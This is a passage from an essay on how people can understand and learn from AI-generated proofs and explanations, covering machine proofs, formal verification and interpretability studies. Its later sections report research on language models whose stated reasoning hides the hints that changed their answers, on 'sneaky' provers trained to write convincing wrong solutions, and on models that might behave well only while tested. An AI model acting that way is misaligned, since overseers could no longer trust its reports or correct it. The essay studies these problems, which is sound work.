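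The second case is the invariant subspace problem. An operator moves the vectors of a space in a regular way, and an invariant subspace is a smaller space, such as a line or a plane, that the operator never moves a vector out of. In complex spaces with a finite number of dimensions (at least two), every operator has one. Whether this is also true in the standard infinite-dimensional space had been an open question for decades. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) describes a five-page paper signed by Claude that answers the question with a counterexample.

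An operator T is a counterexample only if, for every nonzero vector x, linear combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on come arbitrarily close to every vector in the space. A reader therefore has to confirm one property of one operator. Anthropic's researchers checked the argument, so at least a few people have followed it, and a formal version passed the proof checkers. The paper came out on 2 December, so it is too early to say whether other specialists have learned a technique from it.

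Anthropic's handling of an earlier result suggests that how a lab releases a proof also affects how well people understand it. In August 2026, while trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Claude found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. Anthropic reports that Claude offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings. Alpöge and a colleague studied the work to understand it and relate it to earlier research, while another staff member worked with Claude on a Lean version. People had therefore begun to understand the result before it was released. Alpöge chose not to wait for this before releasing the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

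### Hundreds of papers at once

Each of these proofs had a few experts ready to spend days or weeks on it, but most machine proofs do not. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls that day perhaps the biggest in the history of mathematics. OpenAI describes 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and spent an average of three hours on each result.

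If a specialist needed 40 hours to read one manuscript properly, reading all 722 would take more than 14 working years. The mathematician known as theHigherGeometer (2026) relays a complaint that most of the papers are hard to read even for experts. Only ten of the proofs come with the prompts OpenAI used and a summary of the model's attempts.

Formal proofs help with the volume of results, but less than one would expect from how many there are. Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code and finds that in about 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more than it does. It withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

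According to the complaint that theHigherGeometer passes on, someone asked Claude for a better-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the most important results in the release, and got one. The commentator wonders why OpenAI did not do the same. Much of the difficulty may well lie in the writing, and another model may be able to remove it easily. But one improved paper is little evidence about the other 721, and nobody seems to have tested whether readers understood the new version better.

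### What makes a proof absorbable

Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, draws on research into how people understand computer programs and suggests measuring a proof's size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. Once an idea is in the library, a proof can use it in one line. An author can also shorten a proof by noticing a repeated argument and stating it once as a lemma. A 200-line argument that occurs 50 times fills 10,000 lines, but stating it once and citing it 50 times takes about 250.

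Sernau's rewrite gives this view some support. Deleting unused code barely shortened the proof, whereas restructuring removed more than 99% of it, so most of the original must have been bulk that better organization could avoid. The length also depended on the library, since the original would have been a little over a million lines if Mathlib had already contained the tools that Alpöge's proof needed.

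But size by itself is a poor measure of how hard a proof is to understand. Sernau's readable edition has about four times as much code as the compact one, presumably because people need more than the minimum. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, by Buzzard's account, although mathematicians have understood a proof of that theorem since the 1990s. People learn the main ideas from books and lectures, not from the Lean code. The length of a formal proof is therefore weak evidence of how well people understand the theorem. Letovsky allows that a comprehensible proof and an insightful one may be different things.

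Bessis (2026) argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that new definitions matter more than the length of a proof. He describes one of his best theorems as "shockingly easy to prove" once he had the right definitions. Finding them was the hard part, and other mathematicians later used them in a 700-page book. The natural slope of a knot is a similar case, because the theorem that uses it was easy to state only after somebody had thought of that definition.

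Definitions are also the part of a machine proof that people can reuse on other problems. This is a reason to worry about the Riemann archive, which Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, expects to contain new connections between branches of mathematics that nobody has located. It might be better to start by searching the definitions than the lemmas, since there are far more lemmas. The reuse of definitions also helps explain why *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that formalizing everything in a hurry would probably do lasting damage. A shared library full of badly chosen definitions would make every later proof harder to read.

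A third reason a proof may be easy to absorb is that it contains one reusable idea. The 3SUM proof seems to have had one, since its human authors could improve on the result. The chain of theta lifts may be another such idea. If so, specialists could learn it from a lecture and apply it elsewhere long before anyone has read the rest of the proof. The length of such a proof matters less than whether someone can find and state the idea.

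### Whether a proof needs a reader

Some philosophers deny that a proof nobody can follow is really a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians value proofs because they can share and understand them. A proof they can understand gives them a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Benjamin Friedman, in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this belief basically an appeal to authority.

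The objection has some force, though people did not have to take Alpöge's word, since anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the check. They do have to trust the proof checkers and the people who wrote them, but mathematicians already trust others in a similar way when they cite a long theorem from an unfamiliar field. De Toffoli and Duede accept this, but reply that a person could in principle check an ordinary proof alone.

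In principle, one could check the archive for oneself too. At ten minutes for each of its 1.48 million declarations, this would take about 120 working years. Whoever finished would not have to rely on anyone's testimony, but might still not understand why the theorem is true. Being able to check a proof for oneself and getting insight from it are therefore separate requirements, and De Toffoli and Duede really want the insight.

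Their position also implies, awkwardly, that whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof would depend on how well people explain the archive over the next few years, even if nobody changed a line of it. It seems clearer to say that the hypothesis has a proof but lacks an explanation.

A readable argument can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same result, written without AI. Torres reports that a specialist had been reading the draft for months, and that within about eight hours of its release several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

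Bessis takes his view of the purpose of mathematics from the mathematician William Thurston, whom he quotes as saying that its product is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis was writing in April, before most of this year's results, which partly support his view. Pagel calls the truth of the Riemann hypothesis almost the least interesting part of the news, since computers had checked the first 12 trillion zeros and hardly anyone thought it was false. Mathematicians still filled a lecture theatre, which suggests they wanted more than the answer.

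András Juhász, one of the topologists behind the knot theorem, opposes keeping AI away from certain problems so that people can solve them. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that research should enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries. He imagines cancer researchers turning down a cure that AI could find in weeks because they value the experience of running experiments. This is a strong argument against a ban, but it helps less with the Riemann archive, because Juhász has in mind proofs that people can read, study and generalize. A patient can also benefit from a cure that nobody understands, while much of what number theorists hoped to gain from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was new ideas.

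Still, people can use a verified theorem without any insight into its proof. Thousands of published results begin by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and all of them now hold without that assumption. One is Robin's inequality, which says that for every whole number n above 5,040 the sum of its divisors is less than

e^γ · n · ln(ln n)

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. For n = 10,080 the divisors add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,877. According to Maier, volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing piece of Lean code and obtained a complete formal proof of the inequality. They did not need to understand theta lifts to do it.

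Reusing a theorem this way can be very valuable when the result is a surprise. A computer scientist who was trying to prove that 3SUM needs n² steps can stop, even if they don't understand the new method. But the theorem can be reused only for the cases it covers. Alpöge's archive covers the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions, and number theorists would like the same result for much broader families of functions. They can't tell from the theorem whether the method extends that far. They would have to understand the theta lifts well enough to see which steps depend on the particular functions.

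In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) similarly has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the October papers could do all sorts of new things, some of practical value. He also mentions the alternative of leaving AI models to understand and apply the ideas as well.

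## Language models as teachers of what they know

A language model can answer questions, whereas a grandmaster can't ask AlphaZero the point of a bishop move, and a number theorist can't ask the Lean archive of the Riemann proof what a lemma is for. The model can give reasons for an answer, restate them for a beginner and set exercises, so nobody has to turn its activations into puzzles first. But it generates its reply to "why did you choose that?" by the same process as the rest of its text, and nothing guarantees that the reply describes the calculation behind the choice.

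### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports what produced the answer. They usually can't observe the cause directly, so they introduce one. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

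Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs that contained one. Depending on the model, it acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Young cites an earlier evaluation by Chen and colleagues that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

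People who read only the final answer probably learn even less about the cause. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their answers. Young interprets this as the models recognizing the hint's influence and then suppressing it. Some of the gap may be due to length, since a longer passage is more likely to contain a keyword.

Young cites a result that is especially problematic for teaching. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A student who reads a solution that doesn't mention a helpful hint may find a correct answer and a sound argument, yet learn nothing about how the model arrived at them. The student might then be unable to solve a new puzzle with the same argument, because the model had relied on the hint.

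Training can make a model's stated reasoning less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites research in which rewarding models only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without reducing accuracy. Chen and colleagues had found that similar training improved faithfulness modestly, though the gains soon levelled off, so the effect seems to depend on the model and the measure.

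All these percentages are rough. Young classified the same 10,276 cases using three methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so a single run is weak evidence. Planted hints are also a special case. A model that leaves out a hint may still report its working accurately on a hard problem that it can solve only by writing down the steps.

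### Explanations that predict behavior

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured what a reader can do with an explanation. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, for example whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted how the first one would answer a similar question, typically about a person who differed in one or two details. Each made the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

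gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor is right about 70 patients out of 100 on its own and about 79 after reading the explanations. Its errors fall from 30 to 21, a gain of 9/30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped somewhat.

A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That may be right, but a model could produce the same result without inspecting its own computation if the same tendencies shape both its explanations and its later answers.

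About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run over four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered into the men.

Most of the misleading explanations don't fit the pattern of hidden bias that this example suggests. In questions about a person's income, changing the person's education made the explanation about 1.4 times as likely to be misleading, while changing their sex, race or age made almost no difference. The models seem to have had the most trouble describing how they used the details that mattered most to the task.

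This test is close to a transfer test, except that the learners are language models and the subject is another model's behavior. An overseer needs this kind of knowledge to predict what a system will do next, but a medical student needs something else, because someone who learned to predict a model perfectly could also make all its wrong diagnoses. The questions were also simple and covered a short list of facts, and there was no sign that the models knew anything about heart disease that doctors don't. The newest of these models are about a year old, so the results may not hold for later ones.

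### Agentic interpretability

When an explanation leaves a reader puzzled, the reader can ask for another. Kim and colleagues want to build a research program on this. They use the term agentic interpretability for methods in which a language model actively helps a person understand it, over several turns of conversation, by forming a picture of what the person knows. The person should come away with a better picture of the model. The definition has three components:

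- **Proactive help.** The model offers clarifications and suggests things to explore without waiting for the right question.
- **Many turns.** The person can object, ask for an example or return to an earlier point, and the model adjusts.
- **Mutual mental models.** The model keeps track of what the person understands and where they are confused, while the person learns how the model behaves.

The model's picture of the user can be very simple. If a user says they know nothing about gravitational waves, that remark stays in the conversation and affects later replies. A more elaborate system might keep an explicit record of what the user has understood. Kim and colleagues argue that without any such picture, a model has to guess what the user needs or write enough to cover every possibility. The long generated lessons in the circuit experiment illustrate the second problem.

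Their imagined chess tutor would be a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It would set puzzles just beyond what a player already understands and give one of its superhuman ideas a name, such as super_chess_37. The player could interrupt with questions at any time. The grandmaster in the AlphaZero study who found 33.g4 but missed 18.a4 could have asked such a tutor what the two moves had in common.

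Nobody has built this tutor. AlphaZero has no language, so somebody would have to connect a language model to whatever represents the idea inside AlphaZero. A language model given only the moves can make up reasons for them, as human commentators did for move 37.

Kim and colleagues concede several weaknesses, the first of which is that conversation gives an incomplete picture. A person learns about whatever comes up, and may never ask about the behavior that matters. Researchers who trace a network's mechanisms at least aim for a complete account, although nobody has produced one for a large model.

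Models also often don't know why they behave as they do. Kim and colleagues compare them to native speakers, who speak grammatically but struggle to teach the rules to a foreigner. The researchers hope that a person and a model can work out the reasons for the model's behavior together, with the person proposing test cases and the model responding to them.

The method also depends on a cooperative model. For models that might deceive, Kim and colleagues suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers question a model while switching off or amplifying parts of it, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with changes it did not choose. The idea is appealing but untested, and researchers would need to know which parts to alter.

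They expect evaluation to be especially difficult because the learner is part of the method, which they call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Unlike a written explanation, a lesson changes with each student's questions. This makes an individual lesson hard to reproduce, but it doesn't rule out a controlled experiment. Medical researchers run trials of psychotherapy, where no two sessions are alike, by assigning patients at random and comparing the averages. Researchers could do the same with a tutor, provided they recruit enough learners to account for the extra variation.

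Recruiting people is expensive, so Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could stand in for students while a method is under development. But simulated students might overrate lessons as much as the models that graded the circuit lessons did.

### New words for a model's concepts

The name super_chess_37 comes from a method called neologism learning. Some of the same researchers had argued that people and models lack words for each other's concepts and should add some. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google.

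A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding before it does anything else. Hewitt and colleagues added a made-up word to the vocabulary and left every other number in the model alone. They then collected questions that ended with a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, and paired them with answers that showed the desired property. In the simplest version, training looks for the embedding e that minimizes the average of

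−log p(y | x, e)

where x is the question with its request, y is the example answer, and p is the probability the model gives to that answer. A word that makes the examples more likely has, in a sense, acquired their common property as its meaning. The version they mostly used also pushes the model to prefer the example over its ordinary answer.

Hewitt and colleagues trained new words for seven simple properties, such as brevity, flattery and wrongness, with 2,100 examples each. They then asked Gemma what each word meant. Gemma had never seen a definition, so its descriptions could easily have been nonsense. To test them, the researchers used what they call plug-in evaluation, replacing the new word in the request with its description and measuring how much of the same change the description produced. In the table, 0% is the model's normal behavior and 100% matches the training examples.

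| Property of the answers | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma answered a questionnaire about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into descriptions. The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the words themselves, so Gemma could describe in English something it had learned only as a list of numbers.

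A description that works on a model may still be useless to a person. In an early trial, Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for a word that stood for one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. No English speaker would guess that "lack" means "brief". Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

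Some of these synonyms may reflect the word that training started from more than the concept, because each new embedding began as a copy of an existing word's embedding. For short answers, the starting word was "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". For frequent use of "like", the starting word was "single", and the synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single".

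The long description of wrong answers has a similar problem. It calls for random words, strings of characters, spelling mistakes and the like, and it made Gemma's answers even more wrong than the training examples. A person reading it would expect gibberish and might not recognize an ordinary, well-written mistake. Plug-in evaluation scores a description by its effect on a model, which is a poor guide to what a human reader would learn from it.

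The seven properties were also human concepts that the researchers had chosen in advance. Another experiment came closer to knowledge that only a machine has. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for answers that a Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer. Nobody has defined this property in ordinary language. With the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers had the property, compared with 28% when Gemma was given five examples instead.

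Much of this concept may just be brevity, since 63% of the answers were also short. Hewitt and colleagues point out that requests for answers that were both likely and full of numbers seldom produced short ones. But only 24% of those answers met the probability target, compared with 10% when they asked for numbers alone, so the word seems to mean something besides "short", though less than the headline result suggests. They tested whether Gemma could produce such answers but did not test whether a person could learn to recognize them.

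A word for a concept would give the chess tutor a useful way to refer to it. A player could ask whether a position has super_chess_37, or what would happen without it, as people do with "fork" or "pin". But naming a concept doesn't make it any easier to learn.

### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

Developers can train a model to write solutions that others can follow, instead of asking it to explain itself afterwards. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), after observing that training a model only to get the right answer can make its working harder to read. Trained only for correct answers on grade-school arithmetic problems, their model became more accurate but began solving each question several times over in long, rambling text, and later its solutions were largely unintelligible.

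Their remedy was a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. They wanted two properties. Completeness means that the prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, however cleverly a prover presents it. Real models only approximate either one. Training went in rounds:

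1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using samples from the original prover and from all earlier rounds.
2. The prover practices two roles. As a helpful prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. As a sneaky prover, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next training set, so the same trick rarely works twice.

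In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover worked out Shawna's age correctly but then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By round 3 its arithmetic was correct, but it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and reached 75, an error that someone checking only the arithmetic would miss.

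In the main test in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 people had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. OpenAI's summary reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on solutions from a less optimized one. Their accuracy and speed on the helpful prover's solutions improved from round to round. By the end, they judged these solutions as accurately as the original model's, though the helpful prover solved many more problems.

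The model trained with the prover-verifier game solved fewer problems than the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. According to OpenAI, training with the game kept about half of the accuracy gained by training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% with the game and 80% for correctness alone. Together, these figures imply that the model started near 40%.

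Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than usual, and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was good but people could not follow the solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier can't check anything, while one as strong as the prover makes mistakes that the sneaky prover can easily predict. They add that poorly chosen training settings could also be responsible.

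Solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check, which is encouraging because nobody had trained the prover on human judgments. The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch is weaker, because it comes from a pilot whose ten judges saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or tired along the way.

The judges gained a way to verify answers. Kirchner and colleagues say that a legible solution lets someone check an answer without knowing how the model reached it. To prevent learning, they limited each judge in the main experiment to four hours and never told them whether they had been right. The experiment therefore can't show whether reading the helpful solutions made anyone better at arithmetic. The method also needs training problems with known answers, which are scarce in the areas where machines know more than people.

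Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could rewrite the first model's solutions in readable form, so that the first model's own reasoning wouldn't have to be readable. Kim and Lee built such a translator in 2026. They trained a solver only for correctness. The translator then rewrites its solution for a weak verifier and must keep the same final answer. The solver was right on 57.0% of a set of test problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. A prover trained roughly in the original way, with the same small models, was right on only 22.3%. That is a much larger loss than Kirchner and colleagues saw, so the comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage.

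Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They call their translator faithful because its answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time, but matching answers is a much weaker property than reporting the solver's reasons. A translation is a new argument for the solver's answer. It is fine for someone who wants to check the answer or learn a method that works, but an overseer learns little from it about how the solver reasons. Because the solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, the translator often has to argue for a wrong answer.

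### Putting skill into words

The most direct evidence that people can learn from a language model's account of a skill concerns a human skill. Experts often can't say how they do what they do. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we can know more than we can tell". *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a language model could describe what expert mathematics tutors do when a child makes a mistake.

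The researchers gave GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations. Each ended with a child's mistake and two replies to it, one from a novice tutor and one from an expert. GPT-4o then wrote the steps that the experts seemed to follow. For comparison, the researchers used a three-step framework that an earlier team had developed from interviews with four expert tutors. They also had GPT-4o write two other sets of guidance, one without seeing any conversations and one based on the conversations but limited to three steps.

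The learners were 456 people who had never tutored mathematics, randomly divided into five groups. After reading their guidance and three worked examples, they replied to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap is how much higher, on average, an expert's reply to the same mistake scored.

| Guidance the novices received | Gap to the experts |
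|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| By GPT-4o, without conversations | 0.48 |
| By GPT-4o, from conversations, in three steps | 0.46 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| By GPT-4o, from conversations, in any form | −0.09 |

Novices given the best guidance scored about as well as the experts, and 0.52 points closer to them than novices who had read the experts' own framework. This is a proper transfer test because it used randomly assigned groups, new problems and a comparison with the best account people had produced.

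The improvement was mostly in tone. The advantage over the experts' framework was 0.82 points for caring but only about 0.2 for usefulness, which could be chance. GPT-4o's guidance tells tutors to acknowledge the child's effort and end with encouragement, while the experts' framework lists encouragement as one of ten strategies. So the novices may mainly have learned to add praise. Praise is a real part of what the experts do, and they don't emphasize it in interviews, but it is also among the easiest parts to put into words.

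GPT-4o both wrote the guidance and graded the results, so the novices may have learned to write replies that it rates highly. Cho and colleagues compared its ratings with those of eight experienced tutors on 40 replies, but GPT-4o had written most of the kinds of reply in that sample. Nobody measured whether children learned more from the improved replies.

The result is at best indirect evidence about machine-only knowledge. It suggests that by comparing good choices with weaker ones, an observer can sometimes describe a skill that its owner can't put into words. Press and Golubev's method for explaining chess moves in English makes the same kind of comparison. They explain moves by programs that outplay everyone, which is closer to what an overseer needs, but they didn't test the explanations on human learners. Cho and colleagues did teach people, but only a skill that humans already had.

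Nobody seems to have combined the two. A researcher could give one group of club players the strong moves with English explanations and another group the same moves alone, then test both on new positions. This would be relatively easy to run for an experiment in this field, because club players are far easier to recruit than grandmasters. The explanations might not help, though. David Wu's doubts about putting the judgement behind move 37 into words apply to a language model as much as to a professional player, and a motif such as "gains space on the queenside" is easy to say but incomplete, much like the advice to "praise the child's effort".

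### Persuasion without teaching

The main risk in using a language model as a teacher is that it can write a fluent explanation of anything, including a wrong answer. The reader feels that they understand and trusts the model more, but has not learned to do anything new.

Research on people who make decisions with AI advice gives some reason for concern. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes 74 studies comparing people, AI systems and the two together. Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of cases, a program in 80%, and the doctor with the program's advice in 76%. The pair does better than the doctor but worse than the program, which counts as negative synergy.

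When participants saw the AI's explanations but never learned whether their decisions were correct, the human-AI pair did worse than the better partner by about 0.31 standard deviations. When they also learned the correct answers, the pair seemed to do better, by about 0.30, but the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no benefit. The difference between the two conditions is clearer, though still uncertain.

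A natural interpretation is that people can't tell a good explanation from a bad one until they see how the cases turn out. The data don't prove this, because only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback and none of them varied it within the same experiment, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Many tasks, such as classifying images or predicting house prices, also had little to do with conversation. The result should still concern overseers, who often don't know the correct answer, because explanations went with worse decisions when people got no feedback.

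A transfer test with a comparison group addresses this risk well, because an explanation that only persuades will not raise scores on new problems, even if learners are satisfied with it. Whoever runs the test doesn't need to understand the lesson or judge the model's honesty.

The test is less reliable when the model chooses what to teach. Suppose the fertilizer program teaches a farmer which product suits sandy soil and which suits clay. The farmer then makes better choices on new fields, so the lesson passes the test. But the program never mentioned its rule for fields next to a well, where the usual product contaminates the water. If one field in 20 lies next to a well, a test on 20 random fields has a 36% chance of including none. Even if the test includes one, the farmer will probably score 19 out of 20 and seem well taught.

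The program may have left out the rule because it was hard to explain or because the farmer never asked about wells, rather than to hide it. Kim and colleagues concede this kind of incompleteness, and a transfer test measures only what the lesson contained. The omission matters more when the lesson is about the model itself. A model could teach its overseers a lot of true and useful chemistry and raise their scores, yet leave them no better at noticing when its own advice is bad.

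Developers could make the problem worse by rewarding a tutor for its students' test scores. That would favor material that is easy to teach and common on the test, just as rewarding correctness alone favored unreadable solutions. A tutor that also sets the exam could raise scores even more easily by writing easy questions.

Overseers can guard against some of this by choosing the test problems themselves and including rare cases with serious consequences. They can also have learners predict what the system will do, as Mayne and colleagues had other models do, and look closely at the wrong predictions. A farmer who expects the program to recommend the usual product next to a well, and sees it recommend another, has found something the lesson left out and can ask about it.

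Testing learners' predictions works only for behavior that appears in the cases people try. A model that recognized a test could follow the rules it had taught until the test ended, and the learners' predictions would be correct. No test of the learners would reveal this. Overseers would need evidence from inside the model, and open-model surgery might help provide it if anyone can make it work.
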